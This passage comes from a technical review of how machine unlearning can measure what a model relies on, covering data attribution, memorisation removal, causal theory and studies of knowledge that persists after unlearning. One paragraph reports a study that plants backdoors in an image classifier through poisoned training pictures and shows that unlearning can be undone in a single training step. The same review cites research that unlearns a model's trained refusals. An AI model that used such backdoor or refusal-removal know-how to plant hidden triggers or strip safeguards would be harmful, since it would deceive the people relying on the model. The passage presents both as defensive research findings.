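$$\eta\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}\nabla L(z'),$$

and this product stays the same if $z$ and $z'$ change places. The approximation gets worse as unlearning moves the model further from its starting point. UnTrac-Inv therefore takes only five steps, each on a large batch of test examples.

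Unlearning a dataset might stop the model from answering in that dataset's format, which would make every dataset with the same format look influential. To test this, Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on four small sets of invented questions. The test questions asked which number comes after a given one. Each training set had either the same task as the test questions or an unrelated one, and either the same answer format or a different one. The scores below are standardised within each method, so only their relative sizes matter.

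| Training set | Retraining | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 1.26 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| Same task, different format | 0.69 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Unrelated task, same format | −1.06 | −0.57 | −1.10 |
| Unrelated task, different format | −0.89 | −1.21 | −0.89 |

Both methods correctly rated the two sets with the same task above the two unrelated ones. UnTrac's errors closely followed format, although Isonuma and Titov conclude that format has little effect on the estimates. UnTrac overrated both sets that shared the test's format and underrated both that did not, and the same happened with a second group of invented tasks. This bias looks like a side effect of unlearning, though here it was too small to make UnTrac rate an unrelated task above a related one.

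The harder test was on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Isonuma and Titov trained a model with 125 million parameters on eight collections of books, news, web pages and other text, and trained further models, each with one collection left out. They then compared each collection's estimated and true influence on toxic language (the ToxiGen test set), gender stereotypes (WinoBias) and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA). Every collection had 40,000 text sequences in one version of the experiment, and between 16,000 and 96,000 in the other. The correlations were as follows:

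| Test set | UnTrac, equal sizes | UnTrac, unequal sizes | UnTrac-Inv, equal sizes | UnTrac-Inv, unequal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Real training collections usually differ in size, so the weaker results are more realistic. They still compare well with those of older methods, which estimate influence from gradients without unlearning. With unequal sizes, none of the older methods reached a correlation of 0.1 on ToxiGen or TruthfulQA, although one reached 0.58 on WinoBias and beat both versions of UnTrac. The agreement is modest in absolute terms, since a correlation of 0.4 means that the estimates account for about 16% of the variation in true influence. The figures are also uncertain because each correlation is calculated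 from only eight collections. Isonuma and Titov averaged over several subsets of each test set to make the figures more stable, but this does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few collections.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, had a larger effect than dataset size. UnTrac's correlation on ToxiGen was 0.42 with Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. With plain gradient ascent it was −0.15, so UnTrac tended to rank the collections in the wrong order. Without retrained models to compare against, a researcher could not have known which optimiser gave the more accurate ranking. Isonuma and Titov chose their settings on ToxiGen and kept them for the other test sets, so the results on those sets are a fairer test of the method.

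### Tracing a generated image to individual pictures

Questions about copyright and payment often concern single pictures. Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, learn to remove noise by predicting the random noise added to each training picture. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, and a rise in the loss on a picture means that the model represents it less well.

Unlearning 100,000 training pictures one at a time would take 100,000 runs. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, avoid this with the same reversal as in UnTrac-Inv. They unlearn the generated image $\hat z$ and then look for the training pictures whose loss has risen most. Plain gradient ascent on one image soon damages everything else the model can draw, so they add a penalty:

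$$L_{unlearn}(\theta) = -L(\hat z,\theta) + \frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}F(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pictures and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how much the model's predictions on its training data depend on each parameter. The penalty is larger for changing parameters that matter for many training pictures. The method also changes only a small set of weights, through which the text prompt affects the generated picture.

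The generated image was never in the training data, so this unlearning step can't be checked against a model retrained without that image. Wang and colleagues instead tested the ranking of training photographs that the step produced. They generated 110 images with a model trained on about 118,000 photographs. For each image, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked photographs, trained a new model from scratch, and measured how much worse it represented the generated image. They repeated this with each rival method's ranking. The table gives the average rise in loss, in thousandths.

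| How the removed photographs were chosen | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Gradient method (D-TRAK) | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning with the penalty | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Unlearning without the penalty, one step | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The random row is the baseline. Its value does not grow with the number of photographs removed, so it probably reflects the ordinary difference between the model that made an image and any other model. Relative to that baseline, removing the 500 photographs chosen by unlearning raised the loss by 2.1, compared with 1.3 for those chosen by visual similarity, so unlearning detects something beyond resemblance. Its lead over D-TRAK is smaller than the margin of error, and D-TRAK did better when the measure was the pixel-by-pixel change in the image the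 new model generated from the same starting noise.

The last row matters most for using unlearning as a measurement tool. Without the penalty, the method still raised the loss on the generated image and produced a ranked list of photographs. Only retraining showed that removing those photographs had no more effect than removing random ones.

The test shows that the chosen photographs matter as a set, but gives little information about any single photograph's score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that photographs may interact in ways that individual scores miss. The method is also slow. A follow-up paper, *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), improved the estimate of $F$, but searching 100,000 photographs still took about two hours per generated image. The researchers used this slow method to rank 10,000 candidate photographs for each of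 some 5,000 generated images, then trained a search system to predict the rankings. The search takes seconds, but because the system was trained on rankings produced by unlearning, it will tend to reproduce unlearning's mistakes.

### Tracing an image to a group

An output may owe more to a style or a type of object than to any one picture. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, divide the training data into groups and unlearn each group separately from the full model. For a generated image $x$ and a group $k$, the score is

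$$\text{GUDA}_k(x) = \text{ELBO}(x;\theta_{full}) - \text{ELBO}(x;\theta_{-k}),$$

where $\theta_{-k}$ is the model after unlearning group $k$. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a computable quantity that never exceeds the log probability the model gives the image. A high score means that the image became much less probable after the group was unlearned. Once the unlearned models exist, a researcher can use them to score any number of images.

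Murata and colleagues chose an unlearning method that aims to match the retrained reference. It adds noise to a picture from the forgotten group and trains the model to turn the result into similar pictures from the other groups. The exact form of this method is mathematically equivalent to training on the other groups alone. The working version is only approximately equivalent, because it considers only the ten nearest pictures, omits a correction factor, and adds a term that keeps the model close to the original on retained data. For models that take text prompts, the method trains the model to respond to a request in the forgotten style with what the original model would have predicted for the same subject in a related style.

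On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as horses and cars, the researchers trained ten more models, each with one class left out. GUDA identified the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images, compared with 66.2% for visual similarity, 71.6% for the best gradient method and 10% for guessing. GUDA's main advantage over that gradient method was speed. It took 2 hours in total, while the gradient method took 35 and retraining took 208. With a different unlearning method, GUDA's results matched retraining only 61.9% of the time.

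The second experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles. The top style identified by unlearning, out of 16 candidates, matched the one identified by the reference models for 45.6% of 320 images, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity and about 6% for guessing. The reference models also started from the original Stable Diffusion model. They were fine-tuned without the pictures in a style but kept whatever the generator had already learned about it, so the test covers only the influence of the fine-tuning pictures.

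Murata and colleagues also tried unlearning each generated image and adding up the scores of the training pictures in each style. The totals agreed with retraining only 4.7% of the time, no better than chance. This does not contradict the earlier success with individual photographs, because they scored only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style to save time, and a method that can find a few hundred influential pictures may not give meaningful totals for whole groups.

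GUDA was much worse at ordering the remaining groups. Its rank correlation with retraining was 0.27 for the classes and 0.24 for the styles. Part of the problem may be the retraining ranking itself, which depends on how images are scored even when the counterfactual models are perfect. When Murata and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 classes with the same retrained models but a more direct estimate of probability than the ELBO, the top class stayed the same for only 68% of images. Each class also had only one retrained model, so the comparison doesn't show how often a second training run would have changed the top class.

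### Why data tracing has the best evidence behind it

Data tracing is the best-validated use of unlearning as a measurement because an influence score is meant to predict the effect of retraining without the data. Researchers could therefore compare the scores with actual retraining and discard settings that failed. Without that comparison, plain gradient ascent in UnTrac and penalty-free unlearning of images would both have seemed to work. FUR's irrelevant-step control can reveal side effects, but it can't provide a correct score to compare against.

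Tracing training data is also an easier use of unlearning. A researcher who ranks eight datasets needs only their relative influence, so damage that is the same in all eight unlearning runs doesn't change the ranking. But when the result is a yes or no about one reasoning step, the same damage can determine the answer.

Unlearning-based estimates have been moderately accurate in good validation tests so far, but most of those tests used models far smaller than those in commercial use. Unlearning and retraining can also produce the same ranking without producing equivalent models, and theory suggests that equivalence may be unattainable in general. UnTrac may also overstate the influence of redundant data. When two collections contain the same fact, gradient ascent on one may suppress the fact altogether, even though leaving that collection out of training would have changed little.

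Unlearning has a smaller role in input attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, contributed to the output. Many of these methods compare the input with a baseline that should carry no information, often a black or blurred image, though these can themselves affect the model. Another way to create a baseline is to take a brief unlearning step on the input, then adjust the input until the original model responds to it as the unlearned model responded to the unadjusted input.

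### Removing memorisation and seeing which abilities fail

The experiments so far start from an output and look for its source, while others remove a kind of knowledge and test what the model can still do. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (October 2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues applied this second approach to memorisation, meaning reciting training text word for word. They looked for the parts of the weights that the model seemed to use for memorised text and deleted them, without using a forget set.

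Merullo and colleagues looked for memorisation using curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is high in a few directions, because a small change in any of them stops the model from reciting the passage correctly. But different passages depend on different directions. When the loss is averaged over many texts, it is nearly flat along each of these directions and remains curved along those that many texts depend on. They therefore expected to find memorisation in the directions where average curvature is low.

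To estimate the average, they ran about 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For a weight matrix $W$, they recorded how the incoming activations vary together and how the gradients on the output side do. The two sets of statistics yield directions $v_j$ on the input side, with strengths $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ on the output side, with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix can then be written as

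$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

and the curvature along each component $u_i v_j^{\top}$ is roughly $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two matrices in each of three late layers.

The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On famous quotations, its score fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method trained on examples of memorised text, did almost as well on the training passages (6.0%), but with it the model still completed 60% of the quotations. The researchers then tested the edited model on other tasks and expressed each score as a share of the original model's.

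| Type of task | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86 |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

These results fit the same pattern. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on advanced mathematics questions dropped from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same exam stayed at about 26%. Its accuracy hardly fell on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the rarest, such as the names of companies' chief executives.

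We can conclude that the model does arithmetic from memory only if the edit removed memorisation and little else. The best evidence that it did comes from a different kind of model. Merullo and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the pictures had random labels. A model can learn a random label only by memorising it, so they knew what the classifiers had memorised. The edit reduced the share of these pictures that received their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share that received the correct one from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In these classifiers, the edit separated memorised labels from general knowledge rather well.

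Language models have no such clean division, and the edit selects components by their curvature, not their content. A component has low average curvature if few of the sampled texts depend on it. That is true of a component that stores a memorised passage, but it would also be true of one that implements a genuine method for adding numbers if little of the sample involved addition. Merullo and colleagues raise the similar possibility that the deleted directions may contain precise and sophisticated machinery that is rarely used. They also found that arithmetic problems activate the low-curvature components more strongly than ordinary text does, which supports the claim that arithmetic relies on those components but does not show what the components do.

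Some of the losses may also reflect general damage. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Arithmetic may be easier to disrupt than other tasks, because one wrong digit makes an answer wrong, while a model choosing between a few options can be slightly off and still choose correctly. An edit that did equal damage in randomly chosen directions would help to show how much of the arithmetic loss comes from this fragility and how much from a specific dependence on what the original edit removed.

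The null result for logical reasoning indicates that these tasks do not need the deleted components, although arithmetic and recall do. It doesn't establish that the model reasons without any memorised material. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and the edit was most likely to spare frequently used knowledge.

### Unlearning a scientific result to see if the model can derive it again

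Yang proposes a more ambitious test to establish whether a language model can produce scientific knowledge or only recombine what it has read. The experimenter picks a known result, makes the model unlearn it together with its forget-closure, and confirms the removal with reworded questions, probes of the model's activations and brief retraining. The model then has to derive the result again using a permitted set of axioms and tools. Yang suggests starting with results that a computer can check. A proof assistant such as Lean would verify the new proof of a theorem. If the result is an algorithm such as Knuth–Morris–Pratt, which efficiently finds a word in a long text, the model's program would have to pass hidden tests of correctness and speed.

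The proposal included no experiments. A model that proves a previously open theorem provides the same kind of evidence without unlearning, because its training data contained no proof to recall. Unlearning would extend the test to known results, whose difficulty and history people already understand.

Yang argues that success would be evidence that the model can construct knowledge, and that failure would suggest it depends on stored fragments. Both inferences depend heavily on what the unlearning actually removes. A model might succeed because part of the original proof survived, or fail because unlearning damaged its general ability in mathematics or because the forget-closure included lemmas that any mathematician would need. The closure also has no natural boundary, because it is supposed to contain whatever leads to the theorem, and in mathematics this ultimately includes the axioms,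 which the model is allowed to keep. The experimenter therefore has to choose where the closure stops, and that choice largely determines how hard the task is.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) suggests that current methods would struggle with the first step. The researchers collected claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers, all of which were in a body of text used to train OLMo models. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote eight questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. The researchers divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims in different words. They trained the model to unlearn one set and tested it on both. If unlearning removed the claims themselves, scores on both sets should fall.

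The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning the first set, for OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B. MMLU is a check on general knowledge.

| Model, method and papers | Unlearned questions | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference, computer science | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 59 → 56 |
| OLMo, gradient difference, medicine | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 | 59 → 57 |
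| OLMo, gradient difference, retracted | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 59 → 59 |
| Llama, gradient difference, computer science | 94 → 74 | 78 → 80 | 65 → 63 |
| Llama, NPO with retain set, medicine | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 65 → 47 |
| Llama, NPO with retain set, retracted | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses answers to the particular questions it trains on. The first four rows support this conclusion. In the last two, forgetting spread to the other questions, but MMLU also fell by 14 to 18 points, so the model lost far more than the claims. The scores of 13% and 15% are also too low to be explained by ignorance alone. Many of the questions offer only two answers, and a model that had never seen the papers would get about half of those right by guessing. The unlearned model must have been avoiding the correct answers or failing to answer in the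 required form.

The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers used gradient difference to unlearn the second set of questions about retracted papers from OLMo, the model's score fell from 85% to 44% on that set and from 88% to 55% on the first set. Its MMLU score fell only slightly. Some of the decline may still be collateral damage, because accuracy on questions about related papers fell from 87% to 68%.

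High scores on the other questions don't always mean that a claim survived, because some answers are easy to guess. For example, one claim was that training a multilingual system on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages, which a model could work out without having read the paper. Paul and colleagues looked for statistical signs that the models had seen the papers and checked that answers did not depend on the order of the options. Neither check shows how a model that had never seen the papers would have scored. To measure that, they would need a model retrained without the papers.

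Yang's test has the same problem whether the model can guess a claim or still remembers it after unlearning, because either way it can give the right answer without deriving it. Yang's closure would include paraphrases, so an experimenter would unlearn both sets of questions together, but the first four rows suggest that the model could still answer wordings missing from the list. Stronger unlearning, as with Llama and NPO, creates the opposite risk, that the model loses the general competence it needs for the derivation. The experimenter could detect that loss by also testing the unlearned model on a theorem of similar difficulty that it had not been made to forget.

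## What theory says a reading can show

Incomplete unlearning and collateral damage both threaten Yang's test, and philosophers of causation have studied general versions of these problems. On James Woodward's account, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls the right kind of change "surgical", meaning that Y can differ afterwards only because X does.

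### Conditions for inferring reliance

In an unlearning experiment, X is whether the model has the target information, Y is the behaviour, and the intervention is the unlearning run. Woodward sets four requirements for an intervention, and unlearning can break all of them.

| Requirement | How unlearning can break it |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone determines X | Some of the information survives |
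| It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X | Training pushes directly on the answer, or teaches the model to refuse |
| Nothing that causes or shapes it also affects Y by a route that bypasses X | The order of the original training affects both the behaviour and how easily the fact is unlearned |
| It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged | The model also loses knowledge of geography |

The second requirement excludes cases like the placebo effect, where patients may recover after taking a useless drug because they expect to. The irrelevant-step control that Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran on FUR resembles a placebo group, since it applies the treatment without the ingredient under test.

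Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes several things at once. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, distinguishes side effects that researchers can control for from those they can't. If the intervention also changes another cause of the outcome, researchers can measure that cause and compare cases in which it has the same value. Lost knowledge of Tromsø's latitude is one such side effect, because a control question can detect it. But if the intervention acts on the outcome directly, there is no intermediate cause to measure. The irrelevant-step control addresses this problem only by assuming that an unrelated sentence disturbs the answer about as much as the real step does.

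Estimating reliance can still be possible when unlearning is incomplete. Scheines shows that if effects are linear and an intervention affects Y only through X, dividing its effect on Y by its effect on X gives the effect of X on Y. If unlearning weakened a fact (X) by 40% and lowered a measure of the behaviour (Y) by 0.12, the estimated reliance would be 0.12/0.40 = 0.30. Both assumptions are doubtful for language models.

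Unlike a textbook intervention, unlearning also doesn't set X to a definite value. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses different notation for clamping an activation to a chosen number and for fine-tuning, which changes the parameters without fixing their values in advance. This makes the intervention ambiguous, a problem also found in medicine. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which has one component that protects against heart disease and another that promotes it. Two patients can reach the same total with different mixtures, so "lower the total" does not describe a single treatment.

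"No longer says Tromsø" is ambiguous in the same way. After unlearning, a model might spread probability over many Norwegian towns, say with confidence that Maren was born in Oslo, or refuse to discuss her. Efficacy could be 95% in all three cases, but the answer to the Arctic question would be an uncertain yes, a confident no, or a refusal. Only the first case resembles ignorance. In the other two, unlearning has added a false answer or a refusal, and the behaviour may reflect that addition.

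*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions on activations often push a network into states it would not reach by itself. Some of these states are harmless, but others activate hidden circuits whose effects misleadingly confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Of the unlearning methods described earlier, RMU most clearly carries this risk, because it pushes activations towards an arbitrary point.

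### Two copies of one fact

Suppose the model in the invented example stores Maren's birthplace twice, once with her biography and once in a list of people from Tromsø. Its probability of answering that she was born north of the Arctic Circle is 0.90 when it can use the fact and 0.60 when it can't. One copy might be enough, or each might contribute a signal too weak to matter without the other.

| Copies still working | Either copy is enough | Both copies are needed |
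|---|---|---|
| Biography and list | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| List only | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Biography only | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In both columns, the behaviour's reliance on the fact is 0.30. Unlearning only the biographical copy gives a reading of zero if either copy is enough on its own, and 0.30 if the model needs both. Unlearning each copy separately and adding the two readings therefore gives 0 in the first case, which misses the reliance, and 0.60 in the second, which doubles it.

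The efficacy check may not reveal the problem. If the model uses only the biographical copy to answer "Where was Maren born?", it will no longer answer correctly after unlearning, and the unlearning will look complete.

Scheines's correction for incomplete unlearning fails here too. If an unlearning run disables each copy independently with probability $q$, the expected readings are

$$0.30\,q^2 \quad\text{(either is enough)}, \qquad 0.30\,\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] \quad\text{(both needed)}.$$

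At $q = 0.5$ these are 0.075 and 0.225. Dividing by 0.5 gives estimates of 0.15 and 0.45, which are 0.5 and 1.5 times the true reliance.

Causal theory handles redundancy by defining an effect relative to background conditions. The biographical copy has zero effect while the list is intact and an effect of 0.30 once the list is gone. Under Woodward's definition, quoted in full in Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, X is a direct cause of Y if changing X would change Y with all other variables held fixed "at some value". The biographical copy counts as a cause if the researcher holds the list copy at "absent". To test this, the researcher would unlearn the list first and then the biography, which requires knowing that the list exists.

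A null reading therefore needs more evidence than a positive one. One clean intervention that changes the behaviour is enough to establish reliance, but to establish irrelevance, a researcher must show that no suitable intervention would change it. Baumgartner and Gebharter, writing about the parts of mechanisms, say that only induction or a theoretical argument can support such a claim. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies the same caution to language models, and says that redundancy is ubiquitous in neural networks, both biological and artificial. Tutek and colleagues also cite redundancy as one reason to treat FUR's hard score as a lower bound.

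The experimental evidence for redundancy is fairly old. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* cites five studies from 2019 to 2024 as evidence that researchers can switch off many attention heads, the components that carry information between words, with little visible effect on performance. Those studies show that the models could work without some of their heads, but not that they held spare copies of particular facts. Models may also compensate actively. A 2023 paper by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, listed in the reading notes *Causal Interventions*, called self-repair after ablation (disabling a component) the "Hydra effect". A backup that takes over only when the main route fails would be hard to notice in the intact model. None of these results shows how much the models of late 2026 compensate.

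Unlearning is a form of training, so it could also create a backup. If the behaviour under test resembles the retain examples, the model may learn another way to produce that behaviour while it loses the original one, and the reading would again be too small.

Earlier work on activations dealt with redundancy by repeating the removal. In iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, a researcher trains a linear probe to predict a property from the activations, erases the direction the probe uses, and repeats both steps with a new probe. The procedure finds further copies of the property only in the activations the researcher probes, and only if a linear probe can detect them.

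### Models trained in stages

A researcher would not need to check these conditions separately if the unlearned model were known to behave exactly like the retrained reference. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved that a common class of methods can't guarantee this. Language models learn in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training. Yu and colleagues argue that, for a model trained this way, an unlearning algorithm can have at most two of these three properties:

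- path independence, meaning that it works without knowing the order of the training stages;
- retrain equivalence, meaning that the unlearned model's predictions match the reference's;
- locality, meaning that it uses only gradients computed on the forget set.

Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term are both local and path-independent.

The proof concerns gradient ascent in linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Many settings of the parameters then fit the data equally well, and the order of training influences which one the model reaches. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference in parameters between a model trained on dataset A and then B, and a model trained on B and then A. Both models unlearn the same $k$ examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix $X_U$, with step size $\eta$. After $t$ steps the difference is

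$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\Big)^{t}\,\Delta_0.$$

The forget answers drop out of the formula because they push both models the same way. Any part of $\Delta_0$ along directions used by the forget inputs grows exponentially, while the rest stays the same. A part that starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per step reaches about 0.38 after 20 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that the initial difference always has some component along these directions when the data come from continuous distributions. They also prove that the models' predictions on a large enough test set separate exponentially. Eventually the two models can't both be close to a single reference.

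Giving each model its own reference, retrained in that model's order, would not fix the method in the long run, because the gap between two such references is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. A serious limitation of the theorem is that it guarantees a failure only after enough steps, and long runs of gradient ascent wreck a model whatever its history. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether the divergence appears early.

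Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's imaginary authors, mathematical word problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals. The other three datasets always came in the same order, so all four versions have the same retrained reference, apart from the randomness of training. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one pass through the forget set, measured over a standard refusal and 20 rewordings.

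| Position of the refusals in training | Llama-8B, gradient ascent | Llama-8B, NPO | Qwen-1.5B, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The same algorithm produced very different amounts of forgetting in models trained on the same data. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was weakest when the refusals had come last in training, which Yu and colleagues call a recency effect. The models diverged within a few steps, and smaller learning rates did not prevent this.

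Training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, using six training orders. They then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. In four of the orders only that wording became less likely, and in the other two both unsafe wordings did. So whether unlearning passes a check with reworded questions can depend on a training history the researcher may not know.

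The theorem does not cover methods that use a retain set, alter the original training or rely on certified procedures. It does not apply to FUR, which has a retain term, but that is not evidence that FUR matches retraining. FUR's retain set is very small, and Yu and colleagues note that the amount of retain data that retain-set methods need tends to grow with the complexity of the data.

### Identical outputs, different contents

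Even a perfect match with the reference's outputs would leave the model's contents uncertain. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove this by construction. Let $f$ be the original model, with features $h_f(x)$ in its last hidden layer, and let $g$ be any other model, such as the retrained reference, with output $V_g h_g(x) + b_g$. Now build a third model that computes both sets of features but gives $f$'s a weight of zero:

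$$\tilde g(x) = [\,V_g,\;0\,]\begin{bmatrix}h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{bmatrix} + b_g = g(x).$$

The padded model $\tilde g$ has the same output as $g$ for every input, so it gets the same score on any test of outputs, including accuracy, privacy attacks and distance from the reference. But a linear probe on the hidden layer of $\tilde g$ can recover anything that a probe could recover from that of $f$.

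A simpler example is deleting an image classifier's output unit for one class. The classifier can no longer name that class, but its hidden layers are unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 ways of making a small network forget the digit 3, including this deletion. Almost all reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, so the outputs hardly distinguished the methods. Probes did distinguish them, and no approximate method fell within the range of five retrained networks on every probe.

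They also planted backdoors in a larger image classifier by altering 1% of its training pictures, so that a hidden trigger made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer. An edit based on a tenth of the altered pictures cut the attack's success rate from 77–100% to 1.5–7.8%, depending on the type of trigger. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 altered pictures restored the rate to 76–100%. After the same step, the attack succeeded 1–2% of the time on a classifier that had never had the backdoor.

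The theorem applies only to classes of models that allow padding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that outputs can be enough in more restricted cases, such as a linear model on known features, whose weights can be calculated from its outputs on enough independent inputs. They didn't test language models, but a language model has ample room for features that some outputs don't use, and a researcher can't rule out such features by asking the model more questions.

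### What a single reading needs

A reading is accurate if the unlearned model and the ideal model have the same score for the behaviour being measured, even if they differ in every other way.

A sound reading requires only that the information stop influencing the behaviour, which is a weaker condition than removal. In the padded model $\tilde g$, the leftover features have zero weight, so none of the model's behaviours relies on them. If $g$ is the ideal model without the target fact, $\tilde g$ gives exactly the right reading even though a probe can still find the fact.

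The deleted output unit is more troublesome. It corresponds to a language model that can no longer name Tromsø but still uses the birthplace to answer the Arctic question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' argument therefore undermines the inference from a good efficacy score to the claim that the information no longer has any influence. Null readings depend on this inference more than positive readings do, because when a behaviour has changed, something caused the change, and the remaining question is whether it was the target or a side effect.

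Training order can distort positive readings as well. In Yu and colleagues' two largest models, the change in mathematical accuracy after unlearning the refusals varied by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. This spread doesn't measure error directly, because the four versions could have started with different mathematical abilities, in which case the correct readings would differ too. The evidence is stronger in two of the Llama models, where versions that began with nearly identical predictions on the forgotten and retained prompts diverged during unlearning. They shared a reference, so at least one must have moved away from it.

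These experiments unlearned a whole training stage of 4,500 examples, so the effect may differ in size for a single fact. If a reading could be off by 0.20, the 0.35 in the Maren example would still show some reliance, though not how much, while a reading of 0.10 would show nothing. Comparisons between facts are more easily distorted. If the recency effect holds for individual facts, a fact learned late in training would be harder to unlearn and would give a smaller reading than an equally important fact learned earlier.

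## What remains inside unlearned models

A good efficacy score doesn't rule out that the target still influences a behaviour, so researchers have also looked for the target information inside unlearned models.

### Restoring parts of the original model

An early experiment, which Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) described in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, relied on a common account of how language models store facts. Each layer contains a feed-forward block with two main weight matrices. The first compares the incoming activations with a set of patterns and produces a list of coefficients $m_i$. The second holds one value vector $v_i$ for each coefficient, and the block's output is the weighted sum

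$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

On this account, the value vectors store facts and the coefficients determine which facts the model retrieves. The attention heads then carry the retrieved information to the place where the model writes its answer.

Hong and colleagues took two models with 7 billion parameters and made each unlearn ten well-known concepts. They then undid the changes one component at a time, in windows of five neighbouring layers. Either they put the original value vectors back, or they copied in the coefficients or attention outputs that the original model had computed for the same question. Copying activations from one run or model into another to see what they cause is known as activation patching. The recovery score was

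$$1-\frac{\text{distance from the original predictions after restoring}}{\text{distance before restoring}},$$

so full recovery scores 1.

| What the researchers restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle layers | at least 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, late layers | above 0.4 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
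| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak |

They conclude that fine-tuning changed how the models retrieved the knowledge and left the stored knowledge almost untouched. Recovery from restoring the coefficients alone is good evidence that the value vectors in the last layers still worked, but weaker evidence about the rest of the model. The restored coefficients came from a model that could produce the answer, and they may already have encoded it by that late stage of the computation. The patch would then have supplied the missing information, and the unlearned model would only have converted it into text.

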